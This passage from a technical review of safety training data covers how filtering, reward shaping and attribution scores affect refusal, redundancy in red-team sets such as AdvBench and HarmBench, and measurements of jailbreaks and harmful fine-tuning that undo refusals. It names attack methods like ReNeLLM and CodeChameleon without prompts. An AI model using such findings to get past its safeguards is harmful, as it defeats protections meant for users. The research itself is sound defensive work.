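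The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets of Tülu 3 that supply much of its safety data. One of the removed examples is a curt refusal of a request to trade illegal pornography. The attribution methods tested in *DATE-LM* also confused refusals with harmful examples. The models may have become safer despite losing these refusals, or the refusals may have added little to safety. A developer could find out by restoring the removed examples from both subsets to SafeTulu and retraining.

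The experiment measures the effect of removing 188,000 examples together, so it does not identify which of them were harmful. Reddy and colleagues found some patterns in what the filter removed. In one collection of mathematics problems, for example, the filter was 1.7 times as likely as average to remove solutions in which the model's code had crashed. They present such patterns as hypotheses because nobody has yet retrained a model with only those examples removed.

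### Changing what preference data rewards

With preference data, a developer can also leave the examples unchanged and change what training rewards. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examined Dolci, a public set of preference pairs, and found pairs whose preferred response complies with a harmful request. Training four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on Dolci using direct preference optimization made them refuse fewer harmful requests.

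The researchers compared three remedies. Filtering removes the pairs that teach the unwanted behaviour. Activation steering shifts the model's internal activations along a refusal direction during training. Reward shaping replaces the usual reward r(x, y) for giving response y to prompt x with

r(x, y) + λ s(x, y),

where s measures how strongly the response expresses refusal and λ sets how much that counts. Reward shaping was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

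Bhalla and colleagues point out that filtering can only stop a model from learning something, while reward shaping can teach it more than the data would. If the bad pairs lower the log-odds of refusing by 0.5, removing them all can recover at most 0.5, but reward shaping with a large enough λ can raise the log-odds well above their starting point. Rewriting an example has the same advantage over deleting it, since deletion can only undo what the example taught.

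Steering the preferred responses made the refusal direction less effective in the finished model. Steering the rejected responses worked better, perhaps because many of them were refusals that the model was learning to avoid.

These experiments used measures of refusal to decide what to change and did not estimate the effect of individual pairs. They show that a developer can strengthen refusal without knowing the marginal value of any example.

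### Dropping individual refusals

The smallest of these studies, by Habibi and colleagues, comes closest to the question of single red-team examples. It scored each of the 200 examples described earlier (100 refusals and 100 helpful answers) by its effect on a simple formula that predicts when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses. The formula uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of parts, some of which respond to a recognisable subject such as violence.

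The method has four steps:

1. Select the 75 features whose average activity differs most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from these features. With the features in a table X and the log-probabilities in a list Y, the coefficients are W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where λ keeps them from becoming too large.
3. Take one training step on a single example, measure how X and Y change, and calculate the resulting change in the coefficients, ΔW.
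4. Score the example as ΔW · W, the sum over all features of the change in each coefficient times its original value.

The changes in individual coefficients can show that a refusal affected an unrelated subject, as with the warthog story. The overall score is harder to interpret because it is positive when an example strengthens the formula's existing coefficients, whether they predict refusal or compliance. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of −3, so it predicts compliance. An example that changes the coefficient to −2 makes refusal more likely on prompts with that feature, but contributes (+1) × (−3) = −3 to the score. Nearly all of the largest coefficients in the study's formulas for harmful prompts were negative, so a high-scoring example does not necessarily make refusal more likely.

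The formula is also a weak substitute for the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 69.6% of the time, while always predicting compliance would have been correct 68.0% of the time. It beat that baseline by more on a set of harmful prompts, half of which the model had refused, with 63.9% correct against 50%. The ranking of features was also unstable. When Habibi and colleagues refitted the formula on three different samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, the lists of the 20 most important features overlapped by only 38% to 54%. The signs of the coefficients were more stable, agreeing between samples for nearly four fifths of the features.

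They tried two ways of using the scores to remove examples. One was an automatic rule that dropped a helpful answer if its score was above the median for refusals, and a refusal if its score was below the median for helpful answers. If the scores could not distinguish the two groups at all, this rule would drop about half of each, or 100 examples. It dropped 86, and the retrained model handled 160 of 200 test prompts correctly, one more than the model trained on all the examples.

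In the other method, two of the researchers manually reviewed 48 refusals whose scores had moved most strongly in the unexpected direction. They looked at the ten features that each refusal had changed most and dropped the refusal if none of those features was both relevant to the prompt and moved in the right direction. For example, a refusal to answer a sexual question had mainly linked refusal to ordinary requests for information. They dropped 34 refusals but agreed only moderately on which ones to drop.

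| Training data | Harmful prompts answered (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 3 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 dropped automatically | 4 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 34 refusals dropped after review | 4 | 28 | 84.0% |

The first two rows are the models compared earlier, and the counts again follow from the study's precision and recall. Dropping the reviewed refusals raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, almost entirely by reducing over-refusal, but accuracy remained slightly below the original model's.

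The improvement may have little to do with which refusals the researchers dropped. All 34 removed examples were refusals, so the training data went from 100 refusals and 100 helpful answers to 66 and 100. Removing any 34 refusals would probably have reduced over-refusal, since Bianchi and colleagues saw it grow as they added safety examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random baseline, used one random seed, and drew their selection and test prompts from overlapping pools.

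A developer could easily add the missing baseline at this scale by dropping 34 random refusals from the training data, retraining, and repeating this with perhaps 20 different draws. If the model trained on the reviewed set made fewer unnecessary refusals than nearly all of the models trained on random sets, the review would have identified training refusals that were worth removing. This comparison wouldn't change the finding that the model trained on 66 refusals refused 96 of the 100 harmful prompts, only one fewer than the model trained on all 100 refusals.

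## How much of a safety dataset is redundant

Habibi and colleagues removed a third of the refusal examples from their training data with almost no loss of safety. This suggests that many red-team examples are redundant, meaning they overlap so much that each adds little when the others are present. Examples can overlap in three ways, and detecting each requires different evidence.

| What the examples share | Example | How to detect it |
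|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical wording | "How do I pick a lock?" and "How can I pick a lock?" | Comparing the texts |
| An attack technique | Requests for a burglary plan and for a forged prescription, both disguised as film scripts | Testing the technique on topics missing from the training data |
| The refusal they teach | Requests for a phishing email and for a fake charity appeal, if training on either makes the model refuse both | Retraining without each one, then without both |

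Two examples can mean almost the same thing but affect a model's safety differently. A similarity filter might keep only one of "How do I break into a house?" and "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." But Bianchi and colleagues found that training on instructions produced safer models than training on questions. An even mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone, so a developer could safely remove some of the instructions but not all of them.

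### Near-copies in AdvBench and HarmBench

Comparing texts takes the least compute, and it finds many near-copies in two widely used collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts within each collection and counted a prompt as having a near-copy if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. Of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, about 89% had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.85, more than 45% at 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99. In an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 6% had one at 0.85. At the same threshold, 16% of HarmBench prompts had a near-copy, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K.

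These percentages overstate how much a developer could delete, because one prompt from each group has to stay. If the near-copies all came in pairs, a rate of 45% would mean the developer could delete 22.5% of the prompts. The amount that counts as redundant also depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.85 may follow the same sentence pattern but contain different requests.

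Researchers use both collections mainly as tests. Near-copies in a test distort the measured value of every training example. Suppose a test has 500 harmful prompts, with 40 groups of ten near-copies and 100 prompts unlike any other. A training example that teaches the model to refuse all ten prompts in a group lowers the attack success rate by 2 percentage points, while one that teaches it to refuse a single unusual prompt lowers the rate by only 0.2 points. If the developer keeps one prompt from each group, the test shrinks to 140 prompts and each example lowers the rate by 0.7 points.

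Attribution scores have the same distortion when their target is an average over the test prompts. An influence function uses the gradient of that average, and Data Shapley adds up an example's values on each prompt, so both count each group ten times. A developer may have a good reason to give some requests more weight, for instance because real users make them more often, but the number of copies in a public dataset is a poor guide to how much weight a request should get.

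Near-copies also make a test less precise than its size suggests. If the model always treats all ten copies in a group alike, the 500 prompts carry as much information as

500² / (100 × 1² + 40 × 10²) ≈ 61

independent prompts. At an attack success rate of 10%, the standard error is then 3.8 points, whereas 500 independent prompts would give 1.3.

### How few examples are enough

Comparing the text of prompts cannot show whether differently worded ones teach the same refusal. A simple way to look for this overlap is to vary the number of safety training examples and see where safety stops improving.

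Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 safety examples for a large improvement, but harmfulness began to fall with only 100. They saw similar patterns in three models. However, they tested the models on direct requests but not jailbreaks, so their results show redundancy only among examples of refusing direct requests. They also never trained on more than 2,000 safety examples.

A model that already refuses harmful requests may need far fewer. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, fine-tuned the chat model Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples from a simulated customer, a tenth of them harmful, and used a small set of safety examples to preserve its refusals. Whenever the gradient g of the customer's data conflicted with the gradient s of the safety data, they removed the conflicting part:

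g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s.

Yi and colleagues then compared two losses for the safety examples. The ordinary loss trains the model to reproduce a reference refusal. The other, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, trains it to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. With 10 safety examples, the attack success rate was 31.5% under the ordinary loss and 4.6% under the KL loss. Using more examples, up to 200, lowered the KL rate only slightly, to between 3.5% and 3.9%. They report that the ordinary loss needed at least 100 examples for comparable safety. In a harder case, where a fifth of the customer's data was harmful, 100 examples still left the rate at 11.7% under the ordinary loss, compared with 4.4% under the KL loss.

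The eleventh safety example was therefore nearly worthless under one loss and probably valuable under the other. The KL loss gets much of its information from the original model's outputs, and the safety examples mainly supply the prompts for comparing against them. The KL loss would not work this way if the original model had never learned to refuse.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much larger datasets in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They trained two models on each of three public safety datasets in full and on a random sample of 2,400 examples from each. The table gives the average attack success rate across six sets of harmful prompts and the average over-refusal rate across five sets of harmless ones.

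| Model and dataset | Attack success, 2,400 examples | Attack success, full set | Over-refusal, 2,400 examples | Over-refusal, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.3% | 2.0% | 52.1% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1, TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 3.1% | 2.5% | 47.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1, WildJailbreak (262,000) | 17.7% | 10.8% | 36.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5, TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 5.1% | 2.8% | 35.4% | 40.4% |
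| Qwen3.5, TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 4.2% | 3.9% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5, WildJailbreak (262,000) | 10.2% | 10.1% | 33.2% | 28.5% |

In five of the six cases, discarding between 87% and 99% of the data raised the attack success rate by less than 2.5 points. In the sixth, it raised Llama's attack success rate by 7 points. Even these differences may be partly due to the amount of training, because models trained on the full sets took many more steps.

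For Qwen, 99% of WildJailbreak looks redundant if attack success is the only measure. But the dataset also contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Training on the full set reduced over-refusal by 4.7 points, a benefit that attack success doesn't measure.

Surplus refusals can also be harmful. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 refusals they had selected, it answered 2.1% of harmful prompts and refused 56.5% of harmless ones. When they replaced half of those refusals with helpful answers to alarming but harmless requests, it answered 4.4% of harmful prompts and refused 27.7% of harmless ones. The replacement is worthwhile unless the developer considers a one-point rise in harmful prompts answered more than about 12 times as bad as a one-point rise in harmless prompts refused.

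The overlap has a limit, and safety may worsen quickly beyond it even if earlier cuts had little effect. In a separate experiment with the same Llama model, training on 1,200 random examples from TRIDENT-Core gave an average attack success rate of 13.1%. If the training settings were comparable, going from 26,000 examples to 2,400 raised that rate by half a percentage point, and going from 2,400 to 1,200 raised it by another 10 points.

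### Dropping half of a refusal dataset

Liu and colleagues used a harder test of safety. They trained Llama2-7B on refusals and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics problems, of which between 0% and 30% were harmful. Finally, they measured its attack success rate on 1,000 harmful prompts. To find refusals whose effect survives this later fine-tuning, Pharmacist gives each refusal i a weight

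γᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

and adjusts the numbers w to minimise

f(θ(w) − α∇h(θ(w))).

Here θ(w) denotes the parameters after training on the weighted refusals, and h is the loss on 200 harmful answers, so subtracting α∇h simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning. The function f is the loss on safe answers to the same 200 prompts. This is called bilevel optimisation because finding the best w requires training the model, itself an optimisation problem, for each choice of w.

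Because Pharmacist takes only one trial training step, a refusal's weight rises if its gradient matches ∇f better than the weighted average of its batch does. If two identical refusals in a batch have equal weights, they receive the same adjustment, so Pharmacist cannot directly keep one copy and drop the other.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over five proportions of harmful data. The subsets had 5,000 examples for BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and 2,500 for the smaller RepNoise-Refusal.

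| Refusal dataset | All examples | Random subset | Pharmacist's subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (11,604) | 62.08% | 65.12% | 61.58% |
| RepNoise-Refusal (5,018) | 25.92% | 29.52% | 25.88% |

A rate of 62% measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 2.2 points. Averaging five runs would reduce this to about 1 point if their errors were independent, but the runs probably shared test prompts, which would put the true standard error between 1 and 2.2 points. Dropping random BeaverTails examples worsened the rate by 3.04 points, which is between 1.4 and 3.1 standard errors. For RepNoise-Refusal, the rate worsened by 3.60 points, which is between 2.1 and 4.4 standard errors. Pharmacist's advantages over the full datasets, 0.50 and 0.04 points, are too small to distinguish from zero.

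Pharmacist's advantage over random selection is larger but depends on its settings. In the BeaverTails test with 10% harmful data, the advantage was 3.8 points. When Liu and colleagues varied the step size, the batch size and the number of harmful answers, Pharmacist's rate ranged from 58.7% to 66.3%, and six of the alternative settings did worse than the random subset. They chose their final settings after seeing these results, which favours Pharmacist. But its subset also beat the random one for three models, three fine-tuning tasks and five training methods. Some of these comparisons may have reused the same random subset, so one unlucky draw could explain part of Pharmacist's advantage across them.

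The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of examples within it. Training on all 5,018 examples of RepNoise-Refusal gave an average rate 36 points lower than training on all 11,604 examples of BeaverTails.

### What an average hides

Dropping 6,604 random examples from BeaverTails raised the attack success rate by 3.04 points, or about 0.0005 points per example. That average could mean that each dropped example was worth 0.0005 points, or that 30 of them were worth 0.1 points each and the other 6,574 nothing. In the second case, a developer who relied on the average would undervalue the 30 examples by a factor of about 200.

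The average benefit per example also depends on how many examples are kept. With T-Vaccine, a training method meant to make refusals harder to undo, the attack success rate fell from 64.3% at 1,000 selected examples to 51.3% at 5,000, or about 0.003 percentage points per added example. Using all 11,604 gave 54.6%, so the remaining examples brought no further benefit.

The rare valuable examples are likely to include those that cover an attack technique missing from the rest of the data. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and check its safety before replying. Training on a sample of 500 of the 80,000 examples was enough to make models strongly resistant to jailbreaks. Yet models trained only on 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak were less resistant to three other jailbreak methods than models trained on the full set, which included examples of those methods.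 If the sample of 500 was random, it would have contained about 100 examples of those methods. Against those attacks, a few examples of the methods used may therefore have helped more than tens of thousands of others.

Repeating a technique on new topics can still help when a developer has only a few examples of it. *Rapid Response* (2024) fine-tuned a guard model, which screens prompts sent to another model, on a few examples of each new jailbreak and on automatically generated variations. This substantially reduced the success of both those jailbreaks and unfamiliar ones, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The variations helped the guard model generalise from the few originals. The second and third variations of an example may be useful even though the hundredth might add almost nothing.

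A developer could try to preserve variety by selecting examples that activate different features inside a model. Li, Yu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often on safety prompts than on ordinary ones. They then built a training set one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt with the most new features per word. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked 8th because it touched on several risks, while a 212-word request that kept returning to one theme ranked 18,773rd.

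The table compares five ways of choosing 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core by average attack success rate over the same six sets of harmful prompts.

| How they chose the 1,200 examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.1% |
| Fewest features | 13.2% |
| Clusters of similar texts | 12.2% |
| Most new features | 10.9% |
| Most new features per word | 8.9% |

The best method clearly beat random selection, mostly because of better results on jailbreaks. But choosing examples to cover as few features as possible did no worse than random selection, and it should have done worse if covering more features were the reason for the gain. Length or some other property of the prompts may explain part of it. If the experiments are comparable, more data helped more than better selection, since a random 2,400 examples from the same dataset gave a rate of 3.1%.

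### From a low score to a safe deletion

Deduplication finds similar prompts, and attribution scores could improve on it by estimating how much those prompts affect the safety measure. This can help a developer decide which groups of prompts to include in the dataset. By comparing the training examples' gradients with one another, the developer can also find differently worded prompts that push the model in the same direction. Liu and colleagues did not compare Pharmacist with plain deduplication, so their results do not show how much the extra computation helps.

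A low score is also a poor reason to delete many examples at once. An example may score low because it has no effect, because other examples have the same effect, or because it defends against an attack that the test leaves out. Deleting examples that have no effect is harmless, but deleting examples that share an effect is harmless only while enough of them remain.

When examples are redundant, deleting them by leave-one-out score can be much worse than deleting them at random. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 refusals consists of 1,000 groups of ten, and each group lowers the attack success rate by 0.08 percentage points as long as at least one of its members remains. Every refusal then has a leave-one-out value of zero, so deleting all the examples that score zero would remove the whole dataset and raise the attack success rate by 80 points. Deleting a random half would eliminate only about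 one whole group on average, which would raise the rate by about 0.08 points.

If the developer now deletes the lowest-scoring half, near-copies will tend to be deleted together. Errors move the estimated scores slightly away from zero, and near-copies tend to have nearly the same errors because their gradients are nearly the same. In the extreme case, the developer deletes 500 whole groups and keeps 500 intact, which loses 40 points. Removing all three 1s from the one-parameter model described earlier caused the same problem on a smaller scale. The developer could avoid it here by deduplicating before scoring, or by deleting a few examples at a time and recalculating the scores, because the last member of a group has a leave-one-out value of 0.08. Neither method helps if the scores are wrong for other reasons.

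Real datasets are less extreme, and how much a developer can safely delete from them depends on which examples are removed. On BeaverTails, Pharmacist dropped 6,604 examples without a measurable loss of safety. TaskVary, an earlier method that keeps the safety examples least similar to the customer's fine-tuning data, dropped the same number, but the average attack success rate rose to 76.7%, which is 14.6 points higher than with the full set and 11.6 points higher than with the random subset. On RepNoise-Refusal, TaskVary did about as well as random selection.

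Filters designed for other purposes can also affect safety. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) compared ways of selecting a tenth of a pool of about 300,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning a Llama-3.1-8B chat model. The table gives averages over three seeds. The second column shows how common refusal language was in the selected data relative to the whole pool.

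| Examples kept | Refusal language | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 1 | 81.2% | 9.6% |
| Highest loss | 1.25 | 76.9% | 11.3% |
| Highest quality | 1.47 | 85.1% | 14.4% |
| Most diverse | 1.03 | 82.3% | 10.4% |
| High quality, with the pool's mix of styles | 1.05 | 81.9% | 10.5% |

Keeping the examples with the highest loss increased the proportion of refusal language in the dataset, but the model trained on it refused fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones. Counting the refusals left after filtering is therefore not enough to predict how a filter will affect safety.

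The last row used a penalty that Zeng and colleagues designed to limit such side effects. The penalty grows as the average attributes of the chosen examples, such as refusal style and answer length, move further from those of the whole pool. It kept refusal rates close to those of random selection and preserved nearly all of the quality filter's gain in task performance. A developer could add attack technique to the attributes, which would penalise a filter for removing most examples of one technique. Overall, behaviour changed most when the filters kept only 1% of the data and least when they kept 25%, so the penalty matters most when a filter deletes nearly all of the data.

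### Attacks missing from the test

No attribution method can credit an example for stopping an attack unless the method's target metric covers that attack or similar ones. If the metric also penalizes over-refusal, such an example can receive a negative score, because the metric counts the over-refusal it causes but not the attacks it stops. A developer looking for harmful examples would then delete it first.

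Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) show in *AutoRed* how much the choice of attacks can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on refusals of 2,000 automatically generated red-team prompts, plus 7,000 general instructions, and tested it against several kinds of attack.

| Test prompts | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the same style as the training data | 70.4% | 0.4% |
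| ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and hides them in other tasks | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| CodeChameleon, which encrypts requests | 2.6% | 3.7% |

The same fine-tuning lowered attack success by 70 points on the first test and 25 on the second, and raised it by 1 point on the third. The third test had little room for improvement because the model already resisted almost all its prompts. A developer who used only that test would conclude that the 2,000 refusals were useless, while one who used only the first would greatly overestimate how well they protect against other attacks.

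Rare techniques are easy to miss even when the test prompts come from real attacks. If a technique accounts for 0.5% of attacks, a random sample of 200 test prompts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A sample that includes the technique will usually have only one or two prompts that use it, too few to measure the value of the training examples that defend against it. The developer therefore needs a separate set of test prompts for each known technique.

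A developer can also simulate an unknown attack by temporarily leaving a known one out of the test:

1. Remove all prompts that use the technique from the test, and score the training examples on the remaining prompts.
2. Delete the lowest-scoring half of the red-team examples and retrain.
3. Delete a random half instead and retrain.
4. Test both models on the hidden technique.

If the first model is clearly easier to attack, deleting low-scoring examples is worse than deleting examples at random when the test is incomplete. Both training sets should have the same ratio of harmless to harmful prompts and use the same wording for refusals. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) compares selected jailbreak prompts with random ones this way, using two harmless examples for every harmful one and drawing refusals from 20 fixed templates.

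With three seeds per model, the comparison takes six training runs for each hidden technique, or about 60 runs for ten techniques. If each run uses half of 10,000 examples, all the runs together take about 80 A100-hours at the Llama2-7B rate given earlier. Three seeds are too few to detect a small difference in protection, but enough to detect a loss as large as the 25 points that training gained against ReNeLLM.
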